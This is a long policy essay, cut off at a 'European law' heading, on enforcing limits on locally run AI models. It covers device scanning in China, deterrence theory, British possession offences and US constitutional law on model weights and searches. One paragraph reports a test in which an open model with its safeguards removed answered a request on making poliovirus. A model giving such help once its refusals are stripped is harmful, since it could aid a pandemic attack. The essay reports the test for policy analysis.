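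Informers and companies also help the government enforce its restrictions. In November 2024 officials in Qinghai province offered up to 100,000 yuan ($14,000) for reports of online offences, with opposition to the Communist Party's leadership first on the list. The government has made app stores remove encryption apps, tools for getting around censorship and a popular Quran app, which leaves the police with fewer phones to search for them.

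### Orders in Russia and India

Two later orders resemble Green Dam because they put the duty on manufacturers and sellers. Since 1 September 2025, new phones and tablets sold in Russia have had to come with Max, a state-backed messenger. The authorities had restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram that August, which gave people a reason to use Max.

In late November 2025, India's telecommunications department gave phone makers 90 days to start preinstalling Sanchar Saathi, an app for blocking stolen phones and reporting fraud. It also told them to make sure users couldn't disable the app's functions. Opposition politicians and privacy groups protested, and Apple reportedly planned to resist. The government withdrew the order within days.

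Neither order required a search for banned files. But they suggest that a compulsory app is easier to stop when the public and manufacturers can object before it reaches people's phones, and that a government that controls the networks can make the alternatives worse.

### Searching for AI models in the same way

With small changes, Jingwang Weishi could have looked for AI models. Its developers would have needed to add a file type and the hashes of the banned weights. Like any check based on exact hashes, it would have missed altered files. Someone who kept a banned model would have an obvious reason to alter it, whereas many people in Xinjiang probably had no reason to alter a song or a Quran reading because they didn't know it was on the list.

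Checkpoints also work better for phones than for home computers, because people carry their phones past police officers every day, while a desktop PC with a 13.5 GB model on it may never leave the house.

The cost might not stop a determined government. If an officer needs five minutes to check a device and works 2,000 hours a year, 50 officers could check 1.2 million phones once in a year, and about 42,000 could check a billion devices. If each check required an hour-long home visit, a billion devices would take 500,000 officers. That is a huge police operation, though still much cheaper than the cameras that Bostrom imagines everyone wearing. These figures leave out finding hidden machines, which would probably be the hardest part.

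Only the anti-fraud app fits reasonably well the pattern often attributed to the Chinese cases, in which surveillance begins with a narrow purpose and then spreads. Green Dam's word lists covered Falun Gong from the start, and the Xinjiang apps came from a police force that already treated ordinary religious practice as a threat. The cases are better evidence that the stated purpose did little to limit what the software looked for. Hash matching works on any kind of file, so a police force that scanned disks for banned model weights could add a banned documentary to the same list.

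None of this shows that a limit on AI would lead to such a system. China didn't build these programs in response to a failed limit on chips or software. It already censored the internet, and its police could already stop people and make them unlock their phones. Even with these tools, China doesn't apply its generative AI rules to purely private use. This is only mildly reassuring, because China hasn't tried to ban local models.

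If an international limit included China, a government that already wants to search private devices could use the agreement to justify doing so. It would have less of an excuse if the agreement covered only chips, data centres and developers, and didn't forbid anyone to possess a model.

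## Punishing misuse after the fact

Criminal law mostly responds to reported crimes, whereas Chinese police used their apps to look for offenders before anyone had complained. Somebody reports a fraud or a break-in, the police look for the person responsible, and the prospect of punishment is supposed to deter others. If local AI were handled this way, the police would leave private computers alone until they had a reason to suspect a particular owner.

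### When punishment deters

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats criminals like anyone else deciding how to use their time and money. A person commits an offence if they expect to get more from it than from the alternatives. Suppose that G is the gain, p the chance of conviction and f the punishment expressed in money. For someone who cares only about the average result, punishment deters when:

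p × f > G

If a fraud brings in $1,000 and the fine is $50,000, the break-even chance of conviction is 1,000 ÷ 50,000, or 2%. With a fine of $5,000, it would be 20%. Becker also converts prison sentences into money, by adding up lost earnings and the value the prisoner places on lost freedom.

The formula suggests that, since police, judges and juries cost money, a government could enforce a law cheaply by catching very few offenders and punishing them very severely. Becker thinks this may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh punishments with a low chance of capture. It would also suit a government that wanted to ban local models without monitoring computers. But if the police caught one offender in 10,000, deterring a crime worth $1,000 to the offender would take a fine of more than $10 million. Hardly anyone could pay that, so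 the government would have to threaten a long prison sentence instead.

Long sentences don't seem to deter very well. Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a review by a leading researcher on the subject, concludes that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of what follows. He relies mainly on five studies:

- In a randomised trial, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when the alternative was an almost certain, short spell in jail.
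- California threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group with one such conviction, but the sentences probably cost far more than the prevented crimes.
- Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect.
- Two studies looked at young people reaching the age at which adult courts could sentence them. Neither found a clear fall in offending, although in one of them the young men did expect a higher risk of jail.

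Becker's theory is consistent with this result only if offenders enjoy risk. Nagin's more ordinary explanation is that people can lose their jobs and their families' respect when they are arrested, whatever the court later decides. Tyler (2025) ranks the speed of punishment below its certainty but above its severity, though Nagin considers the effect of speed ambiguous even in theory.

People's beliefs about the risk of being caught also change with experience. Exploring the Problem Space (2022), a blog that quotes Nagin's earlier review, reports that novices expect to be caught more than experienced offenders do, and that people worry less after getting away with something. That is a problem for any ban on running a model at home, because each time users ran one without being caught, they would become more confident that nobody was looking. A 20-year maximum sentence, like the one in the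 proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would do little to change that belief.

### Where the chance of being caught comes from

Nagin describes certainty as a chain of probabilities. Suppose that 30% of fraud victims go to the police, the police trace 20% of the reported frauds to a suspect, and 35% of those suspects end up convicted:

p = 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.35 = 2.1%

This is just enough to deter the $1,000 fraud. If the risk is the same and independent each time, someone who keeps committing it has a 65% chance of being convicted at least once in 50 frauds and an 88% chance in 100. These percentages are invented, but they show how even inefficient policing can catch people who make a living from crime.

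Investigators can get all of this information without software on the offender's computer.

| Misuse of a local model | What can start an investigation | What investigators can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A victim's complaint | Payments, phone numbers and online accounts |
| Hacking | An alarm at the target company | Network records and ransom payments |
| Fake sexual images of a real person | The victim, or anyone who sees them | The account that posted them |
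| Selling models adapted for crime | The advertisement | Payments and hosting records |
| Preparing a biological weapon | A supplier, colleague or relative | Orders, equipment and messages |
| Private use that never affects anyone else | Usually nothing | Files that turn up in a search for another crime |

A search under warrant can reveal more about a person than a monitoring program would, since the police may read everything on the disk, including old conversations with a model. But they search that computer because they already suspect its owner of something, and the owners of other computers lose no privacy.

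Local use does remove one kind of evidence, the provider's records. In *Running a Tintin model locally on your laptop might just transform copyright*, Jenkins (2026) describes the resulting "enforcement gap" in copyright. Hobbyists have fine-tuned an image model to draw in the style of the Tintin comics, and can use a language model to plan the story and write the dialogue. If they run both at home, no AI company receives their data, so rightsholders can't get it either.

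For copyright, the gap is mostly tolerable. A comic that stays on its maker's laptop does the Tintin estate very little harm. If the comic appears on a website, it is as visible as any other copy, and the estate could sue without knowing which model drew it. Jenkins, who doesn't call for more monitoring, suggests that copyright might have to focus less on individual copying, and that a law better suited to collective culture could provide payment for some uses of AI.

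### Possession offences in practice

Child sexual abuse material is the main example of a file that is illegal to possess even in private. Police in England and Wales arrest around 1,000 people a month for online child sexual offences, according to UA.News' *Britain bans possession of some extreme pornography*, which summarises a Guardian report.

Many cases start with a report from a company rather than a search of somebody's home. American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find to the national clearing house, NCMEC, but not to look for it. Britain is going further. In November 2026 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* that pornography sites would have to use technology to clean up their pages, and that platforms would have to remove users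 as soon as they shared such material. All of this depends on people uploading or sending files, which someone who only runs a language model at home never has to do.

The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 840,000 people in Britain have a sexual interest in children. About 12,000 arrests a year would be 1.4% of that number. An offender's risk of arrest must be higher, because many of those people commit no offence, but the comparison suggests that even a possession law with strong public support and a large police effort misses many offenders in any one year.

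The same Act shows how a possession offence can lead to searches of devices. It gives border officers the power to make travellers unlock a phone or laptop if the officers reasonably suspect that it holds abuse material. Software then takes about 15 seconds to compare the files with the Home Office's database of known images. It copies nothing and ignores files that aren't in the database. But a traveller who refuses without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, and the police can then seize the device and copy everything on it.

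In trials, more than 80% of the travellers whom officers asked agreed to a scan. Officers examined 44 devices, and 70% of the scans produced useful intelligence. The rate is presumably this high because officers didn't pick travellers at random. The software uses much the same method as the apps in Xinjiang, but officers must suspect a traveller before using it, and its list has different contents. Both could also look for banned model weights.

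A newer British offence is a closer parallel to the problem of weights that people have already downloaded. Since 6 November 2026, people in England and Wales have faced up to two years in prison for possessing realistic pornography that shows strangulation or certain kinds of incest, and up to three years if an adult in it plays a child under 16. The Ministry of Justice's guidance, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that possession is a continuing act. Anyone who already had such an image, even in cloud storage, therefore had to delete it before 6 November.

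A legislature could do the same with a model. It would set a deadline for deleting the file and leave the police to prosecute when they happened to find a copy. Officials wouldn't need to know who had downloaded it.

The police don't expect to find most of the newly banned images. A detective told the Guardian that compliance would be difficult to monitor, and the head of her unit wanted officers to concentrate on distributors. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, worried about false claims that the law lets the state monitor people's phones. She wanted the government to explain that the law's main purpose is to clean up pornography sites. The law is a good example of a possession offence that doesn't rely on surveillance, although its first weeks are little evidence of how the police will use it later.

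Britain also plans controls on devices. Mondaq's *Children's Online Safety* (2026) reports that on 8 September the government committed to a law requiring large technology companies to build protections for children into devices, and to stop apps used by children from showing or sharing nudity. These protections could restrict what a device does without reporting anything. But the plan gives some support to the view that governments will turn to controlling devices when punishment and platform rules don't solve a problem.

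### The British offence for AI models

Britain has also made it a crime to possess certain AI models. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* bans making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the offence covers both a file of model weights and a website that runs the model.

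The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model for, so having a general image model isn't a crime, even if a user could misuse it. The factsheet says the government is targeting offenders who optimise models for abuse, for instance by training them on pictures of a particular child, rather than AI developers. A person has a defence if they received such a model unasked and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect it.

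These models have been found because people shared them. The Internet Watch Foundation found an anonymous web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Offenders also sell models to one another for large profits, and these sales can leave payment records. Someone who makes a model alone and shares neither it nor its pictures would be much harder to find.

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but ministers decide when most of its parts take effect. In late August the official text still marked this offence as not in force, so there were no prosecutions from which to judge whether it deters anyone. The pictures themselves were already illegal, so the police can prosecute most people who use such a model for the pictures instead.

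Parliament treated "nudification tools" differently. The government's summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists making, adapting and supplying them as offences, but not possessing them. A legislature can therefore ban making and supplying a harmful model without criminalising everyone who has a copy.

A possession offence can also hinder safety work. The British government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* explains that developers couldn't test whether their models would produce abuse images, because creating one was a crime even in a test. Ministers had to introduce an exemption. A ban on dangerous language models would need similar exemptions for people who study the models or build defences against them, and a small security team might have trouble getting one.

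The hardest part of copying the British offence for language models would be defining which models count as adapted for harm. A model fine-tuned on instructions for making pathogens clearly does, but a model whose owner has only removed its refusals is harder to classify, because a novelist or a toxicologist might use it as well as a poisoner.

### Senator Hawley's bill

In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader ban. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have prohibited importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China. Individuals who violated it would have faced up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

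The bill was mainly about trade and research, but journalists noticed that downloading a Chinese model's weights could count as importing them. A student who downloaded DeepSeek's model to summarise lecture notes might have committed the same offence as a company that bought Chinese technology for its products. Unlike the British offence, this one depended on where the model came from, and the student's purpose would have made no difference. People who already had a copy would probably have been safe, since an import ban applies to bringing something into the country.

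Enforcement could have started with the hubs' download logs, but these wouldn't have identified anyone who got the file from a friend or through a foreign server. Prosecutors would probably have brought a few cases against companies and left most individuals alone. By Nagin's account, the 20-year maximum would have added little deterrence for someone who didn't expect to be caught. No such ban has become law.

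### What suing file sharers achieved

The American record industry tried to deter large numbers of people from copying files at home. In September 2003 it began suing people who shared music on peer-to-peer networks. Its investigators joined the networks, noted the IP addresses of users who offered many songs, and went to court to get their names from internet providers. The industry had taken action against about 35,000 people by the end of 2008, when it gave up its mass lawsuits. Most settled for a few thousand dollars, but Jammie Thomas-Rasset, who fought her case, owed $222,000 for 24 songs in the end.

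According to the Pew Internet and American Life Project, about 35 million American adults were downloading music in 2003. The industry therefore pursued roughly one in a thousand of them over five years. At $3,500 per settlement, the average cost to a downloader was:

0.001 × $3,500 = $3.50

That was less than the price of four songs in Apple's online store, so by Becker's condition the suits should have had almost no effect. Yet Pew found that the share of internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in the spring of 2003 to 14% at the end of the year. Some downloaders may have stopped admitting it. But the suits were front-page news, and many people probably thought the risk was far higher than it was, as novices tend to.

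By February 2004 the share had risen again, to 18%. In *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (2006), Bhattacharjee and colleagues followed more than 2,000 file sharers and found that they shared less after the threats, but that plenty of music remained available on the networks.

Becker's theory also predicts fewer offences when people have better lawful alternatives. Cheap legal music services may have done more than the lawsuits to reduce piracy, and good hosted models might have a similar effect on AI misuse.

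The record companies could find people who shared songs because sharing meant offering the files to strangers. But a person who downloads a model once and then disconnects the computer is visible for a few minutes at most. The industry could also tolerate a lot of remaining piracy because no single copied song did much harm.

### Where punishment fails

Punishment works best against crimes that offenders repeat, that leave traces and that do harm society can survive. Fraud, ordinary hacking and fake sexual images mostly fit this description. The police may miss the first ten offences and still catch the offender at the eleventh, and a court can order compensation.

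None of this applies to an engineered pandemic. The attacker needs to succeed only once, so the risk of arrest doesn't build up over many attempts, and punishment can't undo the harm. The attacker may also be indifferent to punishment. For someone who expects to die in the attack, f in Becker's formula is close to zero, so even certain detection wouldn't deter them.

MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked an open Chinese model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, though its instructions might not work. A person who asked the same question on a disconnected computer would have given the police nothing to investigate. Laws against attempts and conspiracies let police intervene before an attack, but only if somebody notices the preparations.

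Offenders abroad are a more ordinary problem. If a fraudster lives in a country that won't arrest or extradite him, p is close to zero for American victims, however good the evidence. Cooperation can raise p, and MacCarthy notes that the United States and China already work together against scam centres that target Americans. The British model offence also applies to British nationals and companies that commit it abroad, but not to foreigners there.

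### Making publishers and hosts liable

Becker's condition is easier to meet for companies than for individuals. A company that publishes or hosts models has an address, assets and a reputation, so the probability of punishment, p, can be high and the penalty, f, doesn't have to be extreme. Under the British Act, a hosting company isn't guilty of storing an illegal model uploaded by a user if it didn't know about the model and removes it promptly after finding out. If a company commits the offence with a manager's consent, the manager is guilty too. Hosting companies therefore have a strong reason to act on reports, but no duty to inspect their customers' home computers.

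The developer who published the weights could also be held liable for damage, but only up to what it can pay. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of contributing to $100 billion of damage, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. A developer with $1 billion in assets can lose no more than those assets, so its expected loss is only $10 million, and it may publish anyway. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap if insurers would offer it. Courts would also have to decide how much blame belongs to the developer when someone else removed the safeguards, and American courts could do little about a developer in China with no American assets.

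Defences outside the computer can prevent some of the misuse that liability doesn't. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and check who the customer is. It can do this without knowing whether the customer used an AI model, so the check works even if the model ran on a disconnected machine. It also works against people who don't fear prison, because the company doesn't send the DNA. However, suppliers have to look closely at their customers, who are mostly laboratories, and an attacker may need only one supplier that skips the check.

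## Free speech, searches and the possession of model weights

The First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution would restrict how the government could limit local AI. The First protects speech from the government, including the right to receive information, and the Fourth forbids unreasonable searches. Bans on publishing, possessing and using model weights raise different questions under both amendments. American courts don't appear to have decided whether weights are speech, so lawyers argue from cases about encryption, DVDs, 3D-printed guns and obscene films.

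A judge would first ask whether a rule restricts speech at all. If it doesn't, the government needs only a rational reason for it, and most safety rules would pass. If it does, the judge applies one of two tests:

- **Strict scrutiny** is mainly for rules that target speech because of its content. The government has to show a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it, and it usually loses.
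- **Intermediate scrutiny** is for rules that aim at something else but restrict some speech as a side effect. The government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the rule mustn't restrict much more speech than necessary. The government often wins.

### From encryption to printed guns

The slogan "code is speech" comes from a dispute in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program's source code, the text that programmers write and read, but export rules required a licence. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him because cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so the ruling isn't binding.

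In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It sent the case back to a lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny to the export rules. The Second Circuit applied the same test in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) and upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs. The ban targeted the program's ability to decrypt films, which the court didn't consider speech.

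The latest ruling concerns Defense Distributed, a Texas company whose files let a 3D printer make an untraceable plastic pistol. A 2018 New Jersey law makes it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who isn't a licensed gun manufacturer. In February 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the company's lawsuit. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote that code can be speech, but that anyone claiming protection must show that the restricted use communicates ideas. She rejected the comparison with music because a score can't carry out a task merely by being written. She thought a closer parallel was aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products even though they contain information.

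Krause listed five things for courts to consider. They would probably favour Bernstein's source code over a typical model:

| What the court considers | Bernstein's source code | A typical file of model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Technical form | Text that programmers can read | Billions of numbers that nobody can read directly |
| Use in context | Colleagues study, test and run it | Users load it into a program and run it |
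| Who communicates with whom | One cryptographer with others | Mostly a person with a machine |
| Purpose | To explain a method and to encrypt messages | To generate text or images |
| What it communicates | How the method works | Disputed |

Free-speech protection for publishing model weights could depend on the circumstances. A researcher who publishes a small model's weights so that colleagues can check a finding has a stronger claim to protection than a company that publishes the same file as a product.

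Defense Distributed lost because its complaint didn't explain what its files communicated. The court therefore never decided whether the files were speech or which level of scrutiny applied to the law. In April it refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*).

In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026), the company argues that the appeals courts now disagree, and asks whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, reported in September that the Court had told New Jersey to answer the petition. The Court may still decline the case, but a ruling could change the legal position of model weights, even though the files in this case are for guns.

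### The dispute over weights

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people don't generally use weights to express ideas to each other, because weights mainly instruct a machine and even an expert can't understand them by reading them. He rejects the objection that weights convey information about the model, citing the law professor Orin Kerr's argument that everything conveys information about itself. A padlock isn't speech, for example, even though handing it to someone may be the best way to explain how it works.

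With Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, he applied this view to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to certify that a model lacked extremely hazardous abilities or to take precautions that were probably incompatible with an open release. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that such a rule restricts weights because of what they do. The authors expect the rule to survive intermediate scrutiny even if weights are partly expressive. They compare it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it temporarily prevents protesters from burning effigies.

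The lawyer Michel Paradis disagrees. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), he describes a language model's weights as data that represent a body of human speech. People can't read the weights directly, but he argues that they can't read the marks on a CD-ROM either, and those marks can still store speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is itself expressive, even when software does the curating. Developers also choose what a model learns from, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would produce very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts.

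The CD-ROM comparison is the weakest part of this argument. A CD player reproduces a recording somebody made, while a model can produce countless texts that nobody chose. Paradis acknowledges the difference but sees nothing in existing law that makes it decisive. His point about choosing the training text is stronger, especially for a model designed to express a particular outlook. Even then, a rule against helping people make pathogens wouldn't target that outlook.

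The two sides also disagree about algorithms. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the methods for training and running a model, because engineers write them and discuss them as text, but not the weights. Paradis would usually give algorithms the weaker protection and weights the stronger one. If Mark and Scher are right, the government could restrict a finished model more easily than a paper explaining how to make one. (Scher also led the work on MIRI's draft treaty, which would restrict both.)

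Mark and Scher treat *Bernstein* as support for excluding weights from free speech protection, since weights resemble object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. They overstate the ruling, because the Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on whether object code could be speech.

In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues for broad protection of what models produce. He relies on the developer's editorial choices and, above all, on the public's right to receive information from any source. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them, because such a law would also lead them to stock fewer lawful books. Barthold argues that the government likewise can't restrict what people read by putting pressure on AI companies.

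Even if model weights are not speech, a ban on them could restrict access to what the model writes. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) treat sharing weights as conduct. They note that legal scholars who emphasise listeners' rights to a model's output distinguish that output from the components that produce it.

The functional view seems more persuasive when a rule restricts an ordinary open model based on its tested abilities. It gives less support to a government that bans a model because of the opinions in its output. Salib and his co-authors agree that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would be unconstitutional.

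In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok under intermediate scrutiny, mainly because the app could give China data about some 170 million Americans. A model on a disconnected computer gives China no data, so the government would need another justification for banning Chinese models, such as hidden flaws or dangerous abilities.

### Licences and bans on publication

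An order that forbids speech before publication is called a prior restraint, and courts presume it unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher describe the standard the government must meet as proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal court did stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, and it would have the same difficulty suppressing model weights that were already openly published.

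Mark and Scher expect this standard to apply if the government classifies AI research as secret. In 2025, they doubted that speculative risks would meet it. The general research ban in Plan S, which would probably need the most intrusive surveillance, could therefore also be among the hardest limits to defend in court.

A licence for releasing models is easier to defend because developers can still publish if they pass the tests. If weights count as speech, Mark and Scher say that a licensing scheme needs four safeguards:

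1. The law sets clear standards for approval and refusal.
2. Officials decide promptly.
3. The developer can go to court.
4. The government has to justify a refusal.

A scheme that regulates only the time, place and manner of speech, regardless of its content, may not face strict scrutiny. But the result of a test for bioweapon instructions depends on what the model writes, so a court might apply strict scrutiny to a scheme that requires such tests.

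The "adaptable and rolling threshold" in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could violate the first safeguard if it left officials free to choose whom to refuse. Anthropic's draft bill does better on the last two, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge. The Supreme Court allowed a brief delay while a court decides in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. A short waiting period before release would fit that rule fairly well.

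Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it's unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime. This is sensible, since the safeguards are a small burden compared with having a court strike down the whole regime after a dangerous model appears. They would also discourage informal vetoes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, describes the White House telling Anthropic in 2026 not to give more companies access to its Mythos model. Anthropic obeyed, although the legal basis for the order was unclear. Mowshowitz supports formal control of the most advanced releases but fears that improvised control will favour well-connected companies.

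A release ban could survive even the strictest test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group to teach conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher compare this to an open model that gives dangerous people new abilities. But the law in *Holder* covered help given directly to known terrorists or in coordination with them. A developer who publishes weights for everyone doesn't know who will download them, so a court would have to extend the precedent considerably.

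### Possessing weights at home

Police searching Robert Stanley's house for evidence of illegal bookmaking found three obscene films instead. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for having them. It held that a state has no business "telling a man, sitting alone in his own house, what books he may read".

*Stanley* could protect private possession of model weights only if the file counts as information or expression. The Court added that governments could still ban possession of drugs, guns and stolen goods. It also suggested that there might be compelling reasons to ban private possession of some documents, such as defence information that could be used to injure the United States. A prosecutor could compare a model that helps people make pathogens to those goods or to such documents.

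In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on possessing child sexual abuse material at home. Ohio's aim was to protect the children in the pictures and destroy the market for the material, not to control its citizens' thoughts. This suggests that preventing harm to others can justify a possession ban, even for material that would otherwise be speech. But the pictures in *Osborne* recorded a crime against a real child, and making most language models harms nobody in that way. The decision applies best to image models trained on abuse pictures.

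*Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) limited that reasoning. Congress had banned realistic computer-made sexual images of children, even when no real child was involved, partly because the images might encourage abusers. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because the government can't ban speech merely because it might lead someone to commit a crime at some later time. The ruling is a serious obstacle to banning weights for fear of misuse if weights are speech, but the obstacle largely disappears if they are tools, because governments often ban dangerous tools before anyone has used them.

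A recent case applied these precedents to AI. Prosecutors accused Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, of using the image model Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children and of sending some to a minor. A district judge dismissed the charge of possessing them at home. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* reports that the Seventh Circuit unanimously affirmed on 25 August 2026, and that the ruling covers images that don't depict a particular child. According to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the court declared the law unconstitutional as applied to his possession at home, so the law remains in force.

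The Daily Wire reports that the charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor were still pending after the ruling. One judge agreed that precedent required the result but wanted new guidance from the Supreme Court because technology has advanced, according to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026).

The appeal concerned the images, not the model that made them, so it doesn't establish a right to keep model weights. It does show that judges will protect private possession of some AI output even when they find it repellent. If the United States made it a crime to possess a model for generating abuse images, as Britain has, courts would face a new question. A court might uphold the law by treating the model as a tool for making illegal material.

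### Running a model

A law against using AI for fraud or extortion raises few constitutional problems, because the First Amendment doesn't protect speech that is part of such a crime. A ban on running a whole class of models would also stop people from using those models to write letters, translate books and ask lawful questions.

Even Rozenshtein accepts that restrictions on weights might violate users' rights if they prevented people from using models. He notes that the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game, even though the game's object code isn't itself protected. But he adds that most people use closed models or models in the cloud and don't need the weights. A government could therefore argue under intermediate scrutiny that a ban on local use leaves good alternatives.

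The argument is weaker for someone who runs a model locally because they don't want a company to read their questions. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. The Court reasoned that having to ask the government for such material would deter people from reading it. A compulsory register of people who run local models could have a similar effect, particularly for models that answer political questions. The comparison depends on courts treating access to a model as access to information.

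### Searching a home computer

The Fourth Amendment applies even if weights are not protected as speech. Police normally need a warrant to search a home computer. To get one, they must show a judge probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, and the warrant must specify where they will search and what they are looking for. The main exceptions are consent and emergencies. Border officers also have wider powers, and appeals courts disagree about when these officers need suspicion to search a device.

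In *Riley v. California* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices held that the police needed a warrant to look through the phone of a man they had arrested. Officers can search an arrested person's pockets without a warrant, but the Court treated phones differently because a phone can reveal almost everything about its owner's life. A home computer can reveal at least as much.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended some protection to records that companies hold. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location data without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they needed one. It left in place the general rule that people lose protection for information they hand to a company, and lower courts have mostly refused to extend *Carpenter* to the name of the subscriber behind an IP address.

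If Congress banned a popular model, an investigation could therefore go as follows:

1. Police obtain a model hub's download log, probably without a warrant.
2. They ask an internet provider who was using a particular address.
3. They use the download as grounds for a warrant to search that person's home.
4. They search the computer for the model and may come across evidence of other crimes.

The third step would be the main protection. A judge might doubt that somebody still has a 13.5 GB file a year after downloading it, since people delete large files to free up space. But in cases about abuse images, judges have often accepted evidence of fairly old downloads because collectors tend to keep the images. Encryption would be another obstacle, because the Fifth Amendment lets suspects refuse to testify against themselves, and state supreme courts disagree about whether that includes refusing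 to reveal a password.

### Scanning without suspicion

Compulsory scanning would reverse this order. The software would search everyone's computer, and investigators would get their suspicion from the result.

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. Microsoft and Google can therefore compare files on their own services with hashes of known abuse images. *United States of America v. Peter Braun*, from the Eastern District of Wisconsin, describes this practice. If the government ordered the scans, a court would probably treat the companies as government agents. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to private railways that tested workers for drugs under federal rules. This is one reason American law doesn't require online services to look for abuse material.

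The government's best argument that scanning a computer for banned models isn't a search would rest on *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005). In that case, the Supreme Court held that having a dog sniff a car during a lawful traffic stop wasn't a search, because it revealed only illegal drugs, which nobody has a right to possess. A scanner that reported only exact copies of a banned model would reveal similarly little.

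But the Court has been stricter about homes. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), it held that using a drug dog to sniff at a front door was a search. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), it held that attaching a tracking device to a suspect's car was also a search, partly because the police physically intruded on his property. Forcing scanning software onto a computer in a home resembles these cases more than a traffic stop. The comparison with drug dogs also fails for a program that reads prompts, because most of what it examined would be lawful.

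Courts allow some searches without individual suspicion, such as checkpoints for drunk drivers. But in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected checkpoints whose main purpose was to find drugs, because that was ordinary crime control. Scanning for banned weights to prosecute their owners looks much the same. A government could argue that preventing a pandemic is different, and the Court said that police could set up a roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. That exception fits a specific emergency better than a permanent scanner on every computer.

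The rules would be easier to satisfy elsewhere along the model's path:

| Measure | Likely treatment under the Fourth Amendment |
|---|---|
| Inspections of licensed data centres | Often lawful without suspicion if the law limits what inspectors can do |
| A block on the device that reports nothing | Probably not a search, because officials learn nothing |
| A log on the device that police read later | They would normally need a warrant to read it |
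| Automatic reports to the police | Probably a search, and doubtful without suspicion |

A device that only blocks models could still face a First Amendment challenge. Its owner might also argue that disabling part of a computer amounts to seizing property.

### European law

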